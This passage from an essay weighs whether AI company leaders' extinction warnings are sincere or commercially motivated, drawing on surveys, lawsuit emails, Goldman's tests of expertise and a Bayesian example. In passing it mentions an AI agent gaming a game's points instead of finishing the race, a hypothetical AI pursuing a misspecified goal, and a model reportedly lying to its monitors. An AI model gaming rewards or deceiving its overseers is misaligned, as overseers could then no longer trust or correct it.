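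Kayser-Bril relies largely on the timing of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement in a speech, praised American companies' "voluntary rules" seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence fits his account, but she could have had other reasons, including the fear of falling behind the United States. The Act also became law in 2024, with provisions on discrimination and deepfakes as well as on the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril finds it suspicious that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause observed one. That is a fair point against Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic hadn't signed the letter.

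Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the distraction argument so that readers can check each premise. It begins with four supposed effects of talking about extinction:

1. Hype and investment in AI increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks.
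4. Political leaders write laws for future AI instead of present AI.

The argument then needs a second premise, that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues grant that investment grew sharply, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present problems. Against the claim that executives dominate the discussion, they point out that academics, politicians and others without a commercial interest also signed the extinction statement. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is an interested party too, though that doesn't weaken the paper's point about causes.

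The claim that people who worry about extinction worry less about everything else is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, a control group read nothing, while the other participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times for consistency. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

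The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of such headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and in the larger third experiment the difference was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely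 than existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the result and said that worries about AI tend to add to each other rather than compete. It also noted that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was unlikely to be hoping to vindicate the people who warn of it.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one frightening article drives other worries out of a reader's mind, but they can't show what years of such articles do, or how parliaments and newspapers behave. A person can fear both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee that discusses one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open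 the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Extinction did reach the political agenda. In the months before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, officials discussed it in the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Researchers would need to look at hearings, budgets and enforcement to find out whether present harms got less time as a result.

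Warnings about extinction may also do little to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They report that a test of messages on 1,063 respondents supported this. An industry that wanted to avoid interference might therefore prefer the public to think about extinction, although the response to Coxon's post makes that strategy look riskier.

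### A mild law before a harsh one

A company that expects regulation can try to write it by warning of a serious danger and proposing a remedy it can accept. It also wins credit for responsibility. Legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel little pressure to pass another, and a weak national law can override stricter local ones. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses the companies of wanting rules that would legalise their worst practices on surveillance, privacy and the environment while hindering smaller or foreign competitors.

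For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. This worry does not fit well with the usual account of capture, in which large companies ask for strict rules. In 15 of 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider, as one of the industry's methods. Most did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company's support for a law is not enough to show it.

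Bode's version shows how both fears could come true. A licence might be expensive enough to keep newcomers out and still require very little of the companies that hold one. It therefore helps to ask separately who could afford to comply with a proposal and what it would stop a large company from doing.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises this question about Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators with employee-like access would cost Anthropic little compared with a ban on training, but his proposed limits on the rate of progress could cost it a great deal, depending on who set them and how high.

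A company that only wanted light regulation would take a large risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone, because they might believe it and go further than the company wanted, as Bernie Sanders proposed to do. The charge of self-interest would be more convincing if a company that had warned of extinction then worked to weaken the specific duties that would make it less likely. OpenAI's opposition to the California bill comes close to this, although a company can object to a badly drafted law without objecting to safety.

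### Whether alarm is good business

Alexander's general answer is that these corporate plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". Telling customers that the product may kill them invites boycotts, lawsuits and prohibition, and makes every accident look like confirmation of the danger. He also argues that the leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies to promote. Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco and nuclear power can support Alexander's position equally well. Executives in those industries had strong incentives and expensive advice, and none of them concluded that admitting to a possible catastrophe would be profitable. Either AI executives have found a commercial benefit that those executives missed, or their warnings aren't a commercial strategy.

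Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, add that the laboratories usually play the danger down. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts two statements by Sam Altman. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but not that threat. The omission is evidence against the view that he uses extinction as a sales pitch, since addressing Congress gave him an unusually good chance to make it.

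Even some hostile critics of the industry reject the view that the warnings are only a sales pitch. After Coxon's resignation, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that "this isn’t just marketing hype" and that the people giving the warnings believe what they are saying, but he doesn't think anyone else should believe it on their authority.

If fear of extinction helps technology companies, their leaders should be spreading it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in late 2024 by comparing public statements from the heads of the largest ones. He reported in Obsolete that Musk was the only current leader of such a company to state explicitly that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and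 Mark Zuckerberg had described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television, he called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

Sundar Pichai of Google and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, were exceptions. Pichai told an interviewer that the downside was humanity at some point losing control of the technology, and Scott signed the extinction statement. Nadella's position was less settled than one quotation suggests, since he had also said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened.

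Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei became more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Zuckerberg evidently expected fear of AI to bring regulation that his company would dislike.

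These findings are now two years old, and the executives' calls for a slower pace in 2026 have reversed the trend towards cheerfulness. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) calls the danger a story imposed by the AI industry itself. Lovely's comparison still counts against the claim that the whole technology industry invented the danger, but it is less informative about the few companies that do sound the alarm.

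Those companies may have different interests. A reader makes this reply in a comment on Lovely's article, quoting *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. West and Whittaker have helped to lead the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies. The paper describes two companies close to Microsoft lobbying in seemingly opposite directions. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, depends on open-source developers and argued against regulating open-source AI. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open. Both positions were good for Microsoft. Nvidia likewise gains when everyone buys chips, and a company that gives its models away gains when legislators think open models are safe. A company that sells access to a closed, expensive model has less to lose by calling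 powerful models dangerous.

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests a different commercial reason for the calls to slow down. Spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best way to attract investors. If all the leading companies slowed together, each could spend less without falling behind. Arguments about motive can't show how the warnings have affected these companies' share prices or plans to go public.

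The business-model reply is plausible, but it can explain almost anything. People can use it to attribute alarm to selling closed models, calm to selling chips or open models, and silence to caution. One could test it by looking for people with the same interests but different messages, or for people whose message changed while their business didn't. Nadella and Scott worked for the same company and were presumably both wealthy from its shares, yet only Scott signed the statement. Musk warned about AI both before and after he founded an AI company. Business interest doesn't explain either case very well, though it may explain how forcefully people speak and which laws they ask for.

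### The financial interests of those who dismiss the danger

People who accuse the warners of self-interest usually have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict rules could hurt, and he has sat for years on the board of Meta, as Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt point out. His essay presented start-ups as the victims of the cartel, but Meta is one of the largest technology companies in the world and has given away its own models. Sacks, who told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), is a technology investor. Yann LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Ng also invests in AI businesses, and tells his readers that he strongly favours open source.

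For this reason, Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture. They list Andreessen, his firm and LeCun among the accusers whose complaints seem to serve their own interests. Johnston (2026) similarly argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the online criticism that followed Coxon's resignation, including claims that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to publicise the risks.

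Ng lists bad motives for the warnings, but he also says it is hard to guess why any particular person holds a view. He therefore prefers to argue about what a policy would do, which is sensible.

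## The case that the worry is sincere and rests on public arguments

Motives are hard to guess from public statements, as Ng says, but some of the best-known leaders have left better evidence. Several of them discussed the dangers of AI before they had companies to promote. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later exposed many of the founders' messages to one another and some of one founder's private notes.

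A third view, which relies heavily on this record, is that the leaders mean what they say and that their reasons come from arguments anyone could have read years ago. Alexander makes the fullest case for it. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger similarly called the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic.

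### Statements from before the companies existed

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and three other people to argue about the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), is 62 pages long. Amodei had no AI company or job in the industry at the time, so he had no obvious way to profit from fear of AI.

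Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened the meeting by explaining that he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Yudkowsky then described an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so its programmers test it thousands of times and see nothing wrong. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers the world in smiling faces and stops making people happy. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He thought it odd that an AI would have such a crude goal when it would need a detailed understanding of what pleases people to make them smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles, but the programmers would have guessed its goal wrongly from its behaviour.

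Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would make some basic mistake about the world and fail before they threatened anyone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but that working doesn't make it safe.

Alexander writes that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The transcript supports a weaker claim about Amodei, that he took the danger seriously enough to argue about it at length but doubted several of the scenarios people now associate with it. These doubts arguably make him look more sincere, since someone who was only repeating a fashionable fear would have had little reason to question it.

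By July 2017 Amodei was leading safety research at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview, he said he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence (AGI) couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thought this was the likely outcome, and called it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for. He thought there might well be a more than 50% chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as researchers got closer to building it. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

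Amodei's reasons were already public. A year earlier he and five colleagues had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems go wrong. In the interview he illustrated one of its problems with a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's program circled endlessly in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. He worried that a slightly wrong goal can produce behaviour very different from what the designer expected, and that the same mistake in a powerful system could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who was interviewing researchers about superintelligence that summer, wrote in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research was also useful for solving present-day problems.

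Amodei also said in the podcast that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI, which he said would change the meaning of money anyway. But in 2026 he was running a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said too that he was not trying to slow AI progress and that his work might even speed it up a little, though he later asked the whole industry to slow down, also in 2026.

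Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, the same year he co-founded OpenAI, so his warning came less far in advance of the company. In the passage quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he compared the danger with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, recall telling Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to make AI models larger. If their account is right, the founders heard the case for danger from people with no product to sell, but rejected their advice.

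### What the founders wrote in private

A chief executive who warns about AI in public is also addressing customers, investors and legislators. Most of the motives that critics suspect depend on those audiences, so they don't apply to a private email, let alone a diary. Someone who had invented the danger would have little reason to keep up the pretence in either.

The largest collection of such papers comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of betraying its charitable mission. In one of the earliest emails, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

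The email matches what Altman was writing in public, but it is an imperfect test of his sincerity. He was writing to Musk, a potential donor who had been warning about AI for months and already agreed with him. Altman also proposed that the researchers receive "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. A month later he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way, then releasing it with a message about the safety constraints the world needed. He was evidently acting on his concern and also thinking about how it would look.

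The more revealing papers date from 2017, when the founders were negotiating how to turn all or part of OpenAI into a company that could raise billions of dollars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a private call that September. While the founders were comparing legal structures, Ilya Sutskever suggested binding the new company to a mission of minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI. On the same call, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" to tell the story well and keep the moral high ground.

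On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure under discussion would let Musk become the dictator if he chose. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

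This email is probably the best evidence of sincerity in the collection. Its writers confessed to an unflattering motive and risked losing their main donor by sending it. But they were mostly afraid that one person would control a very powerful AI, which is a different danger from an AI that nobody controls. Brockman mentioned the second danger in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but the line appears in a list of ways for OpenAI to keep the moral high ground, which he called its "biggest tool". Brockman may well have believed both that safety was important and that it was good for OpenAI's reputation.

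Musk's private messages are similar. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in February 2023 Altman texted Musk about how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Because the exchange was private, Musk was not trying to impress the public. He did, however, have a reason to justify his quarrel with OpenAI, and he incorporated his own AI company the next month.

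Other documents point towards money and control. In 2017 Brockman asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in November he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares and full control, and that he spoke of accumulating $80 billion for a city on Mars. Its account needs some caution because OpenAI was his opponent in court. But OpenAI (2024) quotes a message of 4 September 2017 between Brockman and Musk's liaison, which describes Musk as close to immovable on holding 50% to 60% of the equity.

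Altman's email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes, is more directly about competitors. Altman wanted to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers, arguing that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email is good evidence that he wanted to hold back rivals. But he planned to do so by giving a model away, whereas AI companies are usually accused of doing it by calling open models dangerous.

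A New Yorker account from April 2026 describes both sincere worry and self-interest inside OpenAI. According to the passage Alexander quotes, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley presented executives with ways to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory of an argument from nine years earlier, and Brockman may remember it differently. Hedley's account is consistent with the podcast, in which Amodei said he hoped AI organisations could be persuaded to cooperate as their number grew.

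The court did not decide who had been honest. In January 2026 the judge ruled that Brockman's notes could support Musk's claim of fraud, because they could be read as showing that Brockman meant to deceive Musk about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) observes that other readings may be innocent. On 18 May the jury rejected the claims after two hours, but only because Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The alleged deception concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not the dangers of AI.

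None of these emails and notes shows a founder admitting to making up the danger, which is the admission that would most damage the third view. However, the lawyers were looking for material about a nonprofit, and each side published the extracts that helped it. Neither side would have had much use for a diary entry in which Brockman worried about extinction or laughed at people who did.

### Sincerity and knowledge

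If Amodei and Altman were worried before they had anything to sell, their worry can't have started with a plan to sell something. It also can't have come from secret models, because those did not yet exist. The early documents therefore suggest that both men were persuaded by arguments, which a listener can judge without trusting either of them.

Inside knowledge could still explain whatever has changed since. In 2017 Amodei considered catastrophe a tail risk and was not trying to slow anything down, but by 2026 he wanted the industry to hold back its models. He attributes the change to recent events, some of which he could observe more closely than the public. The change is therefore better evidence of what he has learned at Anthropic than his basic fear, which is much older.

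Early sincerity doesn't guarantee later sincerity either. A person can keep repeating an old belief after it has become useful, rarely checking whether they still hold it. Ng argues that attention and a wish for consistency push people towards stronger claims, and these pressures affect honest people as well as cynical ones. His argument fits Altman and Amodei only loosely, because both became more cheerful in public in 2023 and 2024, when consistency should have kept them gloomy, and more alarmed again in 2026. The same pressures also affect people who have spent years telling audiences that there is nothing to fear.

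The agreement among founders is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who expect little from AI rarely start AI companies. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 computer scientists expect AI to surpass human intelligence in their lifetimes, and that 30 of those 50, but none of the others, are afraid of it. If ten of the 50 start AI companies and nobody else does, about six of the ten founders will be afraid, compared with 3% of the profession. These numbers are invented, but in general a poll of founders mostly reflects which people choose to start companies.

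The effect is stronger in OpenAI's case because fear seems to have been one of the reasons for starting the company. In his email of May 2015, Altman expressed the belief that AI was coming and that the wrong people might build it first. Someone who shared his fear but thought a new laboratory would add to the danger, as Yudkowsky says he did, would not have founded OpenAI. The heads of AI companies are therefore likely to believe both that AI is dangerous and that nobody can stop it. Krueger agrees with them about the danger but thinks governments could stop the race by restricting the computer chips that every competitor needs.

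The founders did not form their opinions independently. Four leaders publicly supported a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Three of them, Musk, Altman and Amodei, were involved with OpenAI between 2016 and 2018 and heard many of the same arguments there. The fourth, Demis Hassabis, ran the laboratory that OpenAI's founders were trying to beat.

The founders may be right about the dangers of AI. The people who took neural networks seriously in 2015 turned out to understand the technology better than most of their colleagues. But the number of them who agree about the dangers is weak evidence, and surveys of researchers without a stake in the companies are more informative.

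### Interest in the remedy

A person can be both sincerely afraid and ambitious. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the chief executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and want something to defuse the race. He also said they want to make a lot of money, tell themselves somebody else would build it if they didn't, and may sometimes exaggerate for publicity.

Dave Karpf takes a similar view of Amodei. Karpf believes that Amodei, unlike Altman or Musk, has a conscience and means what he says. But he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. This is a reasonable test of priorities, but Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, appears to pass it, since he had just said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale because of safety work.

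Karpf objects mainly to the plan in Amodei's essay, which he calls "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they get in the company's way. He says Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would then have little to change, while its competitors would have to catch up. Karpf prefers a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent while working inside the companies.

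Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. People who think a practice is wise tend to adopt it before recommending it to others, so an honest executive would also propose rules that resemble the company's own habits. If Hedley's account is right, one of Amodei's proposals is also older than Anthropic, because in 2017 people at OpenAI were already discussing a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. In that case, Anthropic's interests may have shaped the details of the current version but can't have inspired the idea.

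Karpf's position depends on separating a diagnosis, a claim about what AI could do, from a remedy, a proposal for what companies or governments should do about it. The remedy deserves more suspicion. Other people can test a diagnosis against experiments and incidents, and many who share Amodei's have nothing to gain from it. A remedy has far more details to adjust. A law, for example, needs a threshold, a starting date, exemptions and inspectors, and a small change to any of these could be worth billions of dollars to one company without altering the law's stated purpose. It is much harder to see how Anthropic would profit from putting the chance of a catastrophe at 15% instead of 5%.

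In 2017, OpenAI's founders broadly agreed that AGI could be disastrous in the wrong hands. Musk wanted to address this by taking control of the new company himself, and when that failed he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he ran. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure that no single person could dominate, and they would have owned shares in it. All three may have been completely honest, since people who are sure of their own good intentions can see putting themselves in charge as a safety measure.

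An organisation can favour a solution that suits its own skills without having a profit motive. MIRI, a small nonprofit, specialised in theoretical research, and its solution at the time required a great deal of it. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of making AI friendly, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", though he allowed that the eventual project might belong to someone else.

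Some critics think that a speaker's position can distort their view of the danger even when they are sincere. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought such fears were probably genuine, but he wrote that the imagined AI pursues growth whatever the consequences, without considering whether it should, much like a technology company. In his view, rich technologists expect a superintelligence to behave this way because they and their companies do.

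Chiang was puzzled that a machine could be brilliant and yet unable to question its own goal, which is close to Amodei's 2013 objection to the smiling faces. Yudkowsky's reply, that the machine might be able to reflect on its goal and see no reason to change it, works equally well here. OpenAI's boat also circled its lagoon because of how the game awarded points, not because of billionaires' attitudes. Chiang may have explained why this fear appeals to technologists, but a fear can appeal for personal reasons and still be correct. His comparison could even make the fear more reasonable, since some companies do pursue growth above all else and governments have often struggled to restrain them.

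Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, had made a related point a year earlier in the New York Times, in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She suggested that affluent white men may see a superior machine as the biggest threat because they face few others, while people who experience discrimination are already being harmed by AI. This plausibly explains which dangers wealthy people notice, but it doesn't show that the dangers they neglect are the only real ones. One of her examples was Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Amodei used the same example in his 2017 interview, explaining that Google had trained the system mostly on photographs of white people and that it gave no warning when an image was unfamiliar. Crawford concluded that a wider range of people should design such systems, and Amodei concluded that researchers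 should teach the systems to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

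## How much an interested expert's word should count

Chiang and Crawford explain why wealthy technologists fear AI, but their explanations don't show that the fear is mistaken. Arguing that a warning is false because the people giving it profit from it is a clear example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from.

In the 1940s the novelist and literary critic C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common version of this mistake, which is to assume that people are wrong and go straight to explaining how they became so silly. He named it after an imaginary five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother tells his father that he only says so because he is a man, and the boy learns that nobody needs to refute an argument. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023)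 reproduces, Lewis recommends treating a belief like a sum. He argues that the only way to find out whether the answer is wishful thinking is to do the arithmetic, and that the thinker's psychology becomes relevant only after someone has found an error.

Lewis also distinguished reasons from other causes of belief. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his complaint that Bulverists think they have reasons while their opponents have only causes. Most people's beliefs have both. Amodei's stake in Anthropic may incline him towards some beliefs about AI, but the Hugging Face break-in is a reason for alarm that others can examine. Andreessen's investments may incline him the other way, but his argument about cartels still needs an answer.

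Lewis's advice works when listeners can do the sum themselves. They can't rerun an internal test on an unreleased AI model, so they have to rely on someone's word, and the speaker's reliability becomes part of the evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives an example in *Experts* (2001). You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

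A speaker's self-interest affects how much weight their testimony deserves, but not whether their argument is sound. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, illustrates a badly chosen goal equally well whoever describes it. But a report that an unreleased model lied to its monitors is weaker evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Most warnings combine argument and testimony, and a listener can separate them by asking which parts would still be convincing if the speaker turned out to be a liar.

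### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five things to look at: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Listeners often can't check an expert's arguments directly, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though Goldman cautions that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. Musk's 2017 reply to Zuckerberg did not answer Zuckerberg's objection. A listener who knows nothing about sandboxes can still notice whether anyone answers LeCun's complaint about them.

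Agreement among experts adds weight to a claim only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Third-party assessments such as degrees, prizes and the opinions of colleagues don't settle this dispute, because the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are on different sides of it. The prize also recognised their work on neural networks, not skill at predicting how societies would cope with the technology.

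Goldman argues that if a listener has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about a rival, and no other basis for choosing between them, the listener should trust the rival more. This rule seldom applies neatly to AI, because people on both sides have money at stake. Goldman worries more about bias shared by a whole research community, because outsiders have trouble seeing it. Researchers who compete for money may get into the habit of overstating their evidence. AI safety researchers at nonprofits could do this too, since donors who fear AI are the most likely to fund them.

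Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person in 2000 could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Listeners who know no astronomy can still recognise that people who keep getting such questions right must know something. A correct forecast of human extinction could not add to anyone's track record, because nobody would be left to check it. Listeners can check what someone predicted about the next year's AI models, though that is a weaker test of the forecaster's judgement about harm.

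Some philosophers doubt that this kind of advice helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether a novice who assesses rival experts will reliably end up with a better-justified judgement. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Both objections are most serious for a listener who wants to choose one expert and believe everything that person says. A listener can instead treat each warning as evidence and ask how much it should change their opinion.

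### A worked example

The usual tool for this is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability after learning something new. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it were real and a 10% chance if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would give 90 correct warnings in those and 90 false ones in the other 900. Half of the warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%.

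Now suppose the expert profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.6 even if the danger weren't real. There are still 90 correct warnings, but now 540 false ones. Only 90 out of 630 are correct, so the same warning from this expert raises the probability to about 14%.

The expert then makes a sacrifice, such as giving up a large amount of money. Suppose people in this position would do so with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. Then 36 of the 90 correct warnings would come with a sacrifice, as would 54 of the 540 false ones. The probability that the expert's warning is correct is now 36/(36 + 54), or 40%.

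The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The table also includes an expert who profits when the public is calm, such as someone whose company would lose sales if people became afraid.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
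|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert warns | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| An expert who profits from alarm warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The same expert warns and makes a sacrifice | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 40% |
| An expert who profits from calm warns | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |

In this example, an interested expert's warning is weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. If the expert would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate would stay at 10%. The warning could lower that estimate only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger. Someone who becomes less worried about AI after hearing a chief executive's warning has made a mistake, unless they had expected the executive to say something even more alarming.

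Much of the argument about the AI companies' motives is over the 0.6 figure. Serazio and others who think danger sells would put it high, while Alexander would put it much lower. If the figure were 0.2, the warning would raise the listener's probability to about 33%.

The calculation for the costly act also assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth. Among cases where the danger is real, people who warn must be no more likely than others to make the sacrifice, and the same must hold among cases where it isn't. This assumption could easily be wrong. An expert might give up one fortune because a career as a famous critic promised another, and that ambition would explain both the warning and the sacrifice. If insincere warners were as willing to make the sacrifice as sincere ones, the sacrifice would add no evidence and the listener should stay at 14%.

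### Why ten warnings may count as one

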